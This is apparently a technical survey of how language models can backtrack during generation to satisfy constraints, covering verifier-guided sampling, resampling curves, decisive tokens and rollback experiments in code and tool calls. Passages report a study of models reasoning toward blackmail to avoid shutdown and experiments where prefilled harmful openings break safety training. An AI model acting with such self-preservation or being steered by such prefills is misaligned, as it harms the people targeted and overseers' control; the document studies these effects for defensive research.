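Suppose the verifier's scores lag by one token, so that it scores the house number at 0.30 and everything directly after it at 0.05. From token 31, the walk now writes the house number in 35% of its moves. But it then goes back with probability 86%, because the weight for going back is 0.30 and the weights for going on add up to 0.05. In the example with zeros and ones, the walk similarly goes back 65% of the time after a 0 and 41% after a 1.

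The walk also produces finished responses in the right proportions, even if the scores along the way are wrong. For any prefix $s$ and child $sa$, multiply the model's probability of writing each prefix by the weight for moving to the other one. With $\pi(s)$ for the probability of writing $s$, both directions give the same number:

$$\pi(s)\cdot \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat V(sa) = \pi(sa)\cdot \hat V(sa)$$

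In the long run, the walk therefore crosses each link equally often in both directions, and the time it spends at a prefix is proportional to the sum of these numbers over the prefix's links. A finished response has only one link, so the time spent there is proportional to $\pi(y)\,\hat V(y)$. If the final score is exact, the finished responses follow the model's own distribution with the violations removed. Errors in the scores of unfinished prefixes affect how much time the walk spends at those prefixes and how quickly it converges, but not the long-run proportions among finished responses.

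### What the guarantee requires and costs

The main theorem makes two assumptions. The score of every finished response must be exact, and the score of every unfinished prefix must lie within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of its true value in either direction. After

$$T = \tilde O\bigl(H^2 (1+\varepsilon)^4 \log(1/\delta)\bigr)$$

steps, where the $\tilde O$ hides constants and smaller factors, the walk is at a finished response with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$. When it is, its distribution differs from the target by at most $\delta$. Here $\delta$ bounds the difference in the probability of any event, such as the response containing a promise.

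Both the number of steps and the low chance of finishing make sense for a walk that is equally likely to go forward or back. Such a walk needs on the order of $H^2$ moves to cover a distance of $H$. With exact scores, it spends the same time at every depth except the two ends, where it spends half as much, so for 35 tokens it is at a finished response one time in 70. Repeating the walk until it ends at a finished response takes about $H^3$ steps in total. Rohatgi and colleagues say this can be reduced to about $H^2$ by making the walk stay longer at finished responses.

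This is a lot of computation for short texts and easy constraints. Ignoring the hidden factors, $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ is 19,600 for the shop's response if the scores can be off by a factor of two, while restarting from the beginning takes 37 tokens on average. By this estimate, VGB takes less computation than restarting only when fewer than about one in 560 fresh responses complies. The steps can also be larger blocks of tokens. If the shop's response consisted of four blocks, $H^2$ would fall from 1,225 to 16, but each step would have to sample a whole block.

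A much faster general method may not exist. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) proves a lower bound for any algorithm that uses a similar approximate oracle. In the worst case, if such an algorithm makes substantially fewer than $n^2$ queries for a text of length $n$, the distance between its output distribution and the target grows in proportion to $n$.

The assumption about the scores is hard to relax. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers a weaker assumption, that each score roughly matches the average of the scores that can follow it. If every step allows a relative mismatch of $\varepsilon$, the worst-case running time for a text of $T$ tokens grows at least as fast as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$, which is about 17,000 for a 5% mismatch and 300 tokens. Small mismatches can add up to a huge error at an early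 prefix, and the assumption behind VGB rules out such errors.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for scores that are accurate only on average over compliant responses. The number of steps rises to the order of $H^5$, and the walk no longer reproduces the right proportions, but it gives most typical compliant responses a reasonable chance of appearing. They show that a small average error on the text that the model usually writes is not enough for any efficient algorithm, and neither is a small absolute error. An estimate of 1% for a prefix whose true value is 0.01% is close in absolute terms but wrong by a factor of 100. Developers usually train and test safety checkers for these kinds of accuracy.

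The shop doesn't meet the requirement of an exact final score either if its checker misses 5% of disclosures. The walk then eventually produces the responses that the checker accepts, in the same relative proportions as the model. As with restarts from the beginning, 0.3% of these responses are unsafe (see the table), even though the walk may erase only a few tokens at a time. A fixed return to token 31 can't achieve this, because it never regenerates the promise.

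### Experiments with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues mainly compared VGB with the forward-only method that uses the same scores. On the task with the letters a, b and c, they trained the verifier instead of inventing its errors. VGB still came closer to the target distribution, and its advantage grew with length. In a second artificial task, some positions were much harder to score than others, so useful information again arrived late. VGB found a valid string faster on this task, and its advantage also grew with length.

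One experiment tested VGB with a small language model trained to write balanced brackets, which had to complete sequences that began with an unusual run of round brackets. With a similar number of queries to the model, two methods that choose among several candidate blocks did not beat VGB on both accuracy and variety at any setting tested. In another test, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a simple Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths more closely than the forward-only method, with an error of 70 against 92, but it was no better on the types of data in the test cases and about equal on variety.

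One experiment used no trained verifier. The model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", and the score depended only on whether an "e" had appeared and how many tokens remained. GPT-4o-mini rated the sentences from VGB as more coherent across a wide range of settings. This suggests that even simple scores can be useful if the system can backtrack.

None of these constraints is a safety rule, and the texts are short. The experimental version also stops at the first finished response it reaches to save time, so the main theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Most of the improvements require extra computation.

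### Going back one step at a time

VGB erases at most one token at a time, whereas the rollback algorithm that Botta and colleagues tested erases a fixed number that the developer must choose. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, give a reason why single steps might be enough. In their model, an algorithm generates one state at a time, such as a partial solution to a puzzle, and may continue from any state it has seen. It knows exactly how many more states it would need on average to reach the goal from each one. They prove that the fastest strategy is to keep generating from the best state so far and discard every new state that is no better. The algorithm never returns to an older state, because the older states were already worse when it left them and it has learned nothing new about them.

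Even this limited rollback can be exponentially faster than no rollback. Azarmehr and colleagues describe a path of $n$ steps where each step succeeds half the time and otherwise leads into a trap. An algorithm that discards each failed step reaches the end after $2n$ states on average, while one that can only run separate attempts from the start needs on the order of $2^n$.

The best state by this measure doesn't always have the highest chance of a safe ending. Continuing from token 31, after the vague promise, takes 13 further tokens on average, compared with 29 from token 9, so the fastest method would leave the promise in the response. The theorem assumes that the algorithm recognises the goal with certainty, so speed is the wrong objective when the checker misses violations.

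The algorithm also depends on good estimates of the expected number of steps to the goal. If the errors are random and the algorithm can average them out by scoring a state repeatedly, it still reaches the goal in a reasonable time. If the errors follow the worst possible pattern, the time becomes exponential, even when each estimate is within a small percentage of the truth. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for VGB, which concerns errors in the estimated chance of success, not in the expected number of steps.

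Azarmehr and colleagues dropped the strict rule in their experiments because an algorithm that follows it can commit to a misjudged state and never recover. Their practical version can return to any earlier state and favors those with better estimates. With GPT-4, it solved 81% of 100 hard arithmetic puzzles in the better of two runs. Tree of Thoughts, a method that develops several partial solutions in parallel, solved 74% and used about a quarter more tokens. On this account, a system has to go back far because its scores are late or wrong. If a shop's checker flagged the promise as it appeared, the system would not have to go back 26 tokens.

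These results are encouraging for the solver approach because they show that a system can go back sensibly without knowing why a response failed, as long as it has reasonable scores. They are also awkward for it because VGB has no counterpart to a backjump. To get from the house number back to token 9, VGB has to undo every token in between, and if it is equally likely to move forward or backward, this takes hundreds of moves. Rohatgi and colleagues experimented with adding momentum, so that the walk tends to keep its direction, to make it more efficient.

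*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk to models that can fill in the positions of a text in any order, under the same kind of assumption about the scores. This walk can erase a token in the middle and keep those on either side, much as Ginsberg's dynamic backtracking could move an early talk without changing the later ones.

VGB also keeps no record of failures, so it can enter the same bad prefix repeatedly. In a constraint solver this would count as thrashing, but the step count in the theorem already allows for these repeats. Adding a nogood would set the score of every matching prefix to zero. That is harmless if no compliant response starts that way, but 35% of continuations after the vague promise comply, and the walk could never reach them if the score were zero. Lowering the score after each failure would be safer, although the theorem assumes that the scores stay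 fixed during the walk. Other samplers record failed prefixes and still reproduce the model's distribution exactly, but they need a checker that can determine with certainty when a prefix has failed.

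## Measuring where a response became likely to fail

The random walk in the previous section needs a score for every prefix, as does any rule that returns to the point where the odds of a safe response fell. Sampling continuations of a prefix, as Kavumba and colleagues did to train their checker, provides this score. Repeating this along a failed response shows where failure became likely and is the closest available substitute for a solver's conflict analysis.

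### Resampling curves

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the failed response at several positions.
2. From each cut, have the model write $N$ continuations with the same settings as before.
3. Run a checker on every finished response.
4. Plot the share that violates the constraint against the position of the cut.

With the values assumed earlier, the shop's curve rises from 10% to 65% at the promise, so that is where the response became likely to fail. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) instead locates the violation itself. It defines the onset as the start of the earliest span that makes a response unsafe, which here is the house number.

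Each point on the curve is an estimate with standard error $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$, where $q$ is the true share, so halving the error takes four times as many continuations. The table gives the error at $q = 50\%$, where it is largest. It also gives the highest violation rate still plausible at 95% confidence if no continuation violates the constraint. The last column assumes a cut before every token and finished responses of 35 tokens.

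| Continuations per cut | Standard error at 50% | Highest plausible rate after no violations | Tokens for the shop's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 points | 17% | 10,080 |
| 64 | 6.3 points | 4.6% | 40,320 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0% | 63,000 |
| 529 | 2.2 points | 0.6% | 333,270 |

The third column matters because some violations are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable token. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, 74% of requests produced at least one harmful response.

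Measuring a full curve after every flag takes too much compute. With 64 continuations per cut, the shop's curve takes more than a thousand times as many tokens as restarting until a response passes. The number of tokens also grows with the square of the response's length, so a 500-token response would take about eight million. Any continuation that passes the checker could also serve as the reply, so the software would usually have a usable response long before it had a good estimate. Resampling curves are more useful for research and for training checkers that need less compute, such as the one Kavumba and colleagues built.

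The checker's errors also distort the curve. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimated the risk of short response openings by sampling 16 continuations of each. It compared candidate checkers on 1,000 responses that already had safety labels. GPT-5 caught 99.6% of the unsafe responses but also flagged 41% of the safe ones. If those rates held at every cut, the shop's 55-point rise over the promise would appear as 32 points. A checker that Huang and colleagues trained caught 94% of the unsafe responses and flagged 6% of the safe ones, so the rise would appear as 49 points. However, its training may have favored that dataset's way of labeling.

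### Telling a drop from noise

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for the tokens at which solutions to mathematics problems went wrong. They took one solution per problem from each of seven models and wrote 64 continuations after every token. If $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$ are the estimated chances of a correct answer before and after token $t$, they call the token a cliff when the chance falls by more than

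$$0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1}) + \hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

The shop's house number would qualify because the value falls by 25 points there, more than the threshold of about 20. No token in the slow decline from the latest order to the front door would qualify, because each lowers the value by only 0.8 points. Near a value of 50%, shrinking the statistical margin alone to 0.8 points would take about 21,000 continuations per cut. Comparing cuts 100 tokens apart would reveal the same decline with far fewer continuations.

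Ko and colleagues then took the wrong solutions that contained a cliff and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. With Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% of those from after it. However, of 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 32% still reached the right answer, in some cases because the model corrected an error. The study took 4,047 hours of computing on A100 processors for 1,610 solutions, or about two and a half hours each.

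Some of the cliffs are probably noise. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of them fall on tokens with a probability above 99%, which can't lower the value by more than one percentage point. If the recorded probabilities are the ones the software sampled from, sampling error must account for nearly all of those drops. This is plausible because the test runs at every token, so over 500 tokens with a constant value of 50%, it would produce one or two cliffs by chance. Comparing fresh continuations from before and after a cliff is more reliable, since false cliffs would narrow the gap between the two sets.

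Bigelow, Zur and colleagues studied this noise in *Forking Fast* (2026). They generated 1.77 billion tokens to analyze how two small models answered 100 multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of continuations per cut, most of the apparent jumps disappeared, leaving long flat or slowly drifting stretches with a few sharp changes between them. They therefore built a statistical model that looks for the sharp changes and averages neighboring cuts within each stretch. It needed about a quarter as much sampling without losing accuracy near the sharp changes overall, though it was slightly less accurate than the raw data at the largest ones.

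### Why a binary search can mislead

Searching for the drop takes less compute than estimating the chance of success at every position. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes pivotal token search, which starts with estimates at both ends of a response. If the two estimates differ by less than a set amount, the method skips everything in between. Otherwise, it splits the text in half and repeats the comparison on each part until it reaches single tokens. In a response of 1,024 tokens with one decisive token, it would need estimates at about 12 positions instead of 1,025.

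The search is certain to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves almost steadily in one direction. Suppose the shop's assistant has a 0.50 chance of success when it starts replying to a customer's request. It first says that it can discuss only orders, which raises the chance to 0.95, and then promises to list everything, which lowers it to 0.45. If the search first splits the response after the promise, it compares 0.50 with 0.45 and skips the whole passage, so it misses the best rollback point, just before the promise.

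Non-monotone curves are common when models solve math problems. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured curves for correct solutions to competition problems, with 128 continuations per cut. Only 15% to 45% of the curves were monotone, depending on the model. Evenly spaced cuts avoid the problem with binary search but can miss a sudden change. In *Forking Fast*, with 30 continuations per cut, the average error near sharp changes rose from 0.07 with a cut every four tokens to 0.16 with a cut every 16, on a scale from 0 to 1.

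### Decisive tokens are often not mistakes

Several studies have used resampling to find the tokens that decide an outcome, mostly in reasoning tasks. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 30 GPT-3.5 responses for each of seven tasks. At every position in a response, they sampled 30 continuations from each token with a probability of at least 5%, then weighted the outcomes by the tokens' probabilities. This took about a million tokens per response. They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in the outcomes.

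The study found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a letter puzzle, 43% of responses to general knowledge questions, and 27% and 30% of responses to two sets of mathematics problems. Some changes occurred where the model stated a false fact, but others occurred at an opening bracket. In the only creative writing task, where a story had to finish with one of two endings, 7% of responses had an abrupt change. Ordinary prose may therefore have fewer clear turning points than a calculation.

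The *Phi-4 Technical Report* notes that pivotal tokens are often choices that lead the model down a less reliable path. In one algebra problem, for example, two ways of rearranging an equation were equally valid, but the model was more likely to finish correctly with one of them. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, compared critical tokens with errors marked by people. They took 100 wrong solutions from each of two mathematics datasets and generated 64 continuations after every token. They defined the critical token as the first from which all continuations failed, provided the success rate stayed below 5% for later tokens.

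The critical token differed from the marked error in 65% of the easier problems and 87% of the harder ones. It came before the error in 56 of the 100 harder solutions and after it in 31. When Lin and colleagues forced the model to choose a different token at the critical token's position, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and over 90% of the problems had a correct solution among 64 attempts. So backtracking to the visible mistake will often mean restarting too late or earlier than necessary.

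### Plans, promises and gradual influence

A single token may be too small a unit for measuring a promise that the model can phrase in many ways. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of whole sentences in 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, using 100 continuations per sentence. It compared the answers that followed a sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations mattered less, because the model would usually have made them anyway once it had a plan. Plans therefore resemble the decisions in a solver, while calculations resemble its deductions. The shop's promise is a plan in this sense.

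*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to safety, using a scenario in which a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The researchers analysed 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models. At first, all types of sentence seemed about equally important, because models often restated a removed idea later. When the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed absent, sentences that planned the blackmail had a large effect, while statements about the model's own survival had almost none. Erasing the shop's promise once could similarly understate its importance if the model soon makes the promise again.

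Inserting handwritten sentences that might discourage blackmail had little effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at the insertion point had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. This favors having the model rewrite the text after a rollback over inserting a prepared warning.

The cause of a failure can be spread across a response. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a misleading hint about a multiple-choice question and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from successive points in that reasoning. Across 40 questions, the model's tendency to choose the wrong answer usually grew gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Rolling back to any one sentence would leave part of the hint's influence in place.

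### Safety training and the first few tokens

For harmful requests, the opening of a response has special importance. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with the base models that developers had built them from. At each token of a harmful answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

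$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{trained}}(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the prefix and $a$ ranges over the possible next tokens. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment. The Llama-2 base model responded harmfully to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

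They attribute this partly to training data, since people rarely write a response that starts to comply with a harmful request and then refuses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a theoretical explanation. Under its assumptions, training mainly changes the early tokens because later ones are already predictable from them.

If the request itself is harmful, these results are a good reason to return to the start, where the model is most likely to refuse. They matter less for the shop, whose customer asked a reasonable question that called for a partial answer. The opening may also matter this much only for refusals. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on school mathematics barely changed across its 20 most probable first tokens, even though the average probabilities of those tokens ranged from 65%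 to 0.001%.

Later training methods have extended the effect deeper into responses. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that such training helped, but less as the harmful text grew longer, and refusals fell to about 40% after 500 harmful tokens. On one set of requests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. When the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, its refusal rate rose above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. A model may therefore be able to refuse late in a response if something prompts it to reconsider.

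Three papers from 2026 report changes later in the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, ordering the training examples in stages made the suppression of unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strong between positions 20 and 100. In *SAVeR²*, a model trained to reason about safety showed high divergence throughout its responses to safety prompts. *ShallowDefend* instead moves the main change to a passage where the model assesses the request before committing to a decision. With such a model, backtracking to the start of that assessment might work as well as a full restart. Divergence alone can't show whether it would, because it measures how much training changed the model's predictions, not whether the change made them safer.

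### Cheaper signals

Using token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates them. In the solutions that Ko and colleagues took from Llama-3.1-8B, tokens the model was not nearly certain of made up 33% of the text but 78% of the cliffs. Tokens other than the model's first choice made up 5% of the text and 53% of the cliffs. Uncertainty can therefore shorten the list of candidates, and some rollback systems for code already use it this way, but most of the uncertain tokens are harmless.

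Lin and colleagues trained one model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then looked for tokens to which the second model assigned a much higher probability than the first did. For one dataset, this took 0.002% of the computation that resampling would have needed. Using this method for safety would require many compliant and violating responses to similar requests.

A checker can also learn to predict the resampling curve. Huang and colleagues trained one that reads the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first few positions. On one dataset, its mean squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best existing checker. A version that saw only the chosen tokens had an error of 0.016, so most of the gain came from training on resampled outcomes. The tests covered only the first 20 tokens, but a rollback system needs predictions at much later positions.

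Other methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found that a probe trained on activations from a model's reasoning predicted whether the final response would be unsafe better than people or language models that read the reasoning text. The probe could often predict this before the model finished reasoning.

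A probe's accuracy also depends on where it reads the activations. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues temporarily inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn and trained probes on the activations there. These probes distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, well above that of probes on the last token of the response. But each training label covered a whole conversation, so the result doesn't show that a probe can find the point where the risk rose.

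Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for an internal signal of whether a model is on the right track. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant had to guess a hidden rule, such as including a dash. They took the first paragraph the assistant wrote after discovering the rule and averaged Qwen3-8B's activations separately before and after the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's activations, which they call the value axis.

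On competition mathematics, the signal fell sharply just before the model reconsidered its approach. Artificially lowering the signal made the model backtrack more, and raising it made the model backtrack less. The signal was also higher for correct programs than for corrupted ones, but the difference was less clear for logical bugs than for shuffled lines. A more basic problem for safety is that the signal tracks the model's confidence that it will achieve its goal, so an assistant that has set out to list every detail could be highly confident while disclosing an address. Training the model to prefer a particular word also raised the signal at that word, so a drop or rise may have little to do with the task.

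### The model's own judgment

The simplest approach is to ask the model where it went wrong. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) found that the leading models of the time struggled to locate mistakes, even in unambiguous cases. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and had it continue from there, its results improved on all five tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to identify the first wrong step, even when given a correct solution.

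Newer models may be much better at finding a mistake in a proof or program, but finding a mistake doesn't always show where failure became likely. In 2026, Shen and colleagues had four leading models label the first mistakes, but the chance of success often didn't fall at those steps. Similarly, a model may correctly label the disclosure of an address as a violation and still overlook the earlier promise that made the disclosure likely.

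Models can be good at recognising that a response is harmful without locating the cause. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B whether its own response was harmful, it caught at least 95% of harmful 500-token openings. The same check raised refusals from 14% to 21% on a benchmark of mostly harmless but suspicious-sounding requests. *Improving Test-Time Search for LLMs with Backtracking Against In-Context Value Verifiers* finds the place to return to with a separate checker that forecasts success after each step. The system uses changes in the forecast to identify the problematic part of a solution, which the model then rewrites. The checker also sees earlier attempts, which makes its later forecasts more certain.

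## Rollback experiments with exact checkers

To test a rollback rule, researchers have to let a system use it and count how often the finished text is correct. The count is most reliable when a program can check correctness exactly. A parser can find the first bracket that doesn't match, a compiler can report the line where a program fails, and a logic solver can determine whether a tool call breaks a formal rule. Researchers can then vary the rollback depth without worrying that checker errors explain the results. But even an exact checker only reports where an error became apparent, and the best return point may be earlier.

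### Returning from a wrong bracket

Botta and colleagues tested an algorithm with two main settings. The quota $Q$ is the number of times it may go back in one text, and the stride $B$ is the number of tokens it erases each time. It works as follows:

1. Sample the next token and add it to the text.
2. If any quota remains, run the verifier on the new prefix.
3. If the verifier rejects the prefix, erase the last $B$ tokens and reduce the quota by one.
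4. Refill the $B$ erased positions with the model's most probable token at each step, without sampling.
5. Repeat until the text is complete.

Once the quota runs out, the algorithm stops checking and finishes the text regardless. A safety system would have to refuse at that point.

The first task used strings of 32 round and square brackets that had to close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The researchers trained a small model on strings with few square brackets, and it learned to complete such strings without mistakes. They then gave it the first 25 to 31 brackets of strings in which most brackets were square, and collected the cases where it went wrong.

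In each case, a valid continuation existed right up to the wrong bracket, so a constraint solver would have undone only that bracket. The researchers removed it, erased between zero and eight more, and had the model continue:

| Further brackets erased | Valid strings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

Replacing only the wrong bracket failed two times out of three, probably because the unfamiliar prefix caused the error and sampling again left that prefix in place. The paper lists 23 mistakes that remained in a later test. The wrong token was the most probable one in all 23, and its probability was above 90% in 13 of them.

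The gain at the greatest depth may not carry over to chatbots. The prompts supplied at least 25 of the 32 brackets, so erasing eight more always removed part of the prompt. The model then replaced some of the unfamiliar text that had caused the trouble. A chatbot can't do this because it can backtrack only to the start of its response, not into the user's request.

Botta and colleagues next trained a verifier to decide when to go back. It was a single linear layer that read the model's activations, and it classified about 93% of held-out strings correctly. Starting from the same difficult prefixes, the algorithm produced these shares of valid strings:

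| Quota | Stride 2 | Stride 4 | Stride 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| 2 | 45.7% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 76.2% | 92.1% |

Long returns worked better than frequent ones. Two returns of four brackets reached 63.4%, while four returns of two brackets reached 51.8%, although both could erase up to eight brackets.

On 10,000 new prompts with many square brackets, a quota and stride of four reduced the number of errors from 240 to 179. Sampling the erased positions instead of refilling them with the most probable tokens resulted in 246 errors. So in this test the benefit came from combining backtracking with the most probable refill. The same refill could backfire in the shop's response, because the algorithm would write the address again if that is the most probable text after the promise.

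### Why a longer return did not help with code

In the second task, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, had to write eight tests for a Python function that adds an item to a list. The score was the number of distinct correct tests as a share of the 800 requested. These are the averages over five runs with their standard errors, all with a quota and stride of four where the algorithm could go back:

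| Verifier | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% ± 4.2 |
| Random numbers | 66.3% ± 2.7 |
| Trained, rejecting below 0.5 | 67.6% ± 1.9 |
| Trained, rejecting below 0.1 | 71.4% ± 1.1 |
| Exact | 71.9% ± 2.2 |

The trained verifier estimates the chance that a prefix is still correct, and the algorithm backtracks only when this estimate falls below 0.1. A low threshold makes sense because the algorithm can backtrack only four times in up to 384 tokens, and each false alarm uses up one of those chances. Backtracking at random brought almost no gain, so the timing mattered.

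The 5.4-point gain is only slightly larger than the baseline's standard error. The evidence is stronger when sampling allows more improbable tokens. Backtracking raised the score from 50.4% to 63.9% when the model sampled from its full distribution, and from 26.9% to 44.0% at a higher temperature, which makes improbable tokens even more likely.

A stride of ten did no better than a stride of four. With sampling from the full distribution, it scored 62.2% and the stride of four scored 63.9%, a difference well within the standard errors. Botta and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama itself was the bottleneck, so that making it rewrite more text gave it more chances to make mistakes.

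Depth may also have helped in only one of the tasks because the mistakes had different sources. The bracket model made mistakes because its prefix was unfamiliar, and a short return left most of that prefix in place. The larger gains with looser sampling suggest that many of CodeLlama's mistakes were unlucky draws, which a short return can fix. The scoring may also have penalized long returns, since it counted each distinct test only once. When CodeLlama always chose its most probable token, it scored just 1.3% because its tests lacked variety, and a stride of ten refills more of the text with most probable tokens.

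Both kinds of mistake could occur in the shop. If the assistant happens to mention a house number in an otherwise careful reply, erasing a few tokens may be enough. If it has already firmly promised to give the address, it is more like the bracket model, and such a short rollback may not work.

### The error line first, then the uncertain statement

A fixed stride treats both cases alike. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *ROCODE*, let the history of failures determine the return point. Their system writes a program statement by statement and checks it after each one with a compiler and any available test inputs. It first returns to the position of the reported error. If the same error recurs, or the report gives no line, it looks for the token with the highest entropy and returns to the start of that statement. The entropy at position $t$ is

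$$H_t = -\sum_{a} p(a \mid s)\,\log p(a \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the text before that position and $a$ ranges over the possible tokens. It is high where the model had several plausible options, so a new attempt from there is more likely to turn out differently. The system also lowers the probabilities of tokens on failed paths.

Jiang and colleagues compared four return rules on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using CodeLlama:

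| Return point | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Start of the program | 50.6% |
| Statement with the reported error | 51.2% |
| Statement with the highest entropy | 49.4% |
| Reported error first, then highest entropy | 57.3% |

Neither the error report nor the entropy was much use alone in choosing where to backtrack. They worked better together, probably because many programming errors are local and the others can be recognized because they recur. The retry calculations also supported using both.

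Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, tested this approach on seven models with eight measures of uncertainty. Their system switches to the most uncertain statement after more than two consecutive failures at the same place. Entropy and the average improbability of a statement's tokens tended to work best, but no measure won everywhere. To separate the contributions, they removed parts of the system and ran CodeLlama on HumanEval:

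| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 23% |
| Return to the reported error | 33% |
| Return guided by uncertainty alone | 27% |
| Both, without penalties on failed paths | 37% |
| Both, with penalties | 39% |

Returning to the reported error added ten points. The second and last versions differ only in the use of uncertainty, so using it added another six.

In another comparison, every method had a limit of 1,536 tokens per problem. Restarting from scratch solved 23% of the problems. Always returning to the error line solved 32%, with an average of 72 rollbacks per problem, which resembles the thrashing of a chronological solver. The combined rule solved 41% with 13 rollbacks and generated about a third fewer tokens than the error-line rule.

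Of 90 harder competition problems, the three methods solved two, two and four. Wu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences like these could be due to chance.

The returns based on uncertainty were often short. In a separate run on HumanEval, the system made 1,346 of them, and Wu and colleagues could compare the return point with a reported error line in 226 cases. The two were within three lines of each other in 86% of those 226 cases. The program passed its next check after 78% of all 1,346 returns, though it could still fail later.

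### Checking a tool call before it runs

Agent-C, the tool-call system that Kamath and colleagues built, also looks ahead. Its solver determines whether any continuation of the session could still satisfy every rule after the proposed call. This is the idealised verifier of Botta and colleagues. It hardly helps with the shop's rule about addresses, but it works well for the rule about confirming a customer's identity first, because no later action can repair a violation of it. If a rule requires the model to close every file it opens, the solver allows the opening and checks at the end whether the file is closed.

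Kamath and colleagues used simulated customer service conversations, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 tasks to each set in which the customer tried to get the assistant to break a rule. These are results for the retail tasks:

| Model | Agent-C | Followed the rules | Completed the task within the rules | Harmful action in adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | No | 38% | 26% | 14% |
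| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 93% | 77% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The measure of completed tasks excludes any task in which the model broke a rule, so some improvement was likely once the violations stopped.

Kamath and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B to compare partial erasure with resubmitting the whole input, as commercial models require. The model followed every rule with both methods, but it completed 42% of the retail tasks with partial erasure and 37% with resubmission. Partial erasure discarded an average of 18 tokens per model call, compared with 257 for resubmission. With an exact check before every action, the choice of return point affects how many tokens are discarded and how many tasks are completed, but not safety.

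Agent-C can go back further than necessary without wasting much work. In one example, a customer wants a refund sent to a PayPal account, but the policy allows only the original payment method or a gift card. Changing the payment argument would be enough, yet Agent-C erases the whole call. Calls are short, so working out which argument broke the policy would save little.

Agent-C's guarantee covers only tool calls, and it depends on someone correctly translating the policy into formal rules. At the shop, Agent-C could block an address lookup until the assistant had confirmed the customer's identity, but it couldn't check whether the reply disclosed an address already in the conversation.

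### Returning to any stored prefix

The systems described so far return to a point in the current text. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every partial solution the model has written, so the search can return to any of them. The paper tests this on mathematics and science problems whose answers can be graded exactly. During the search, however, a trained reward model scores the partial solutions, and its scores can be wrong.

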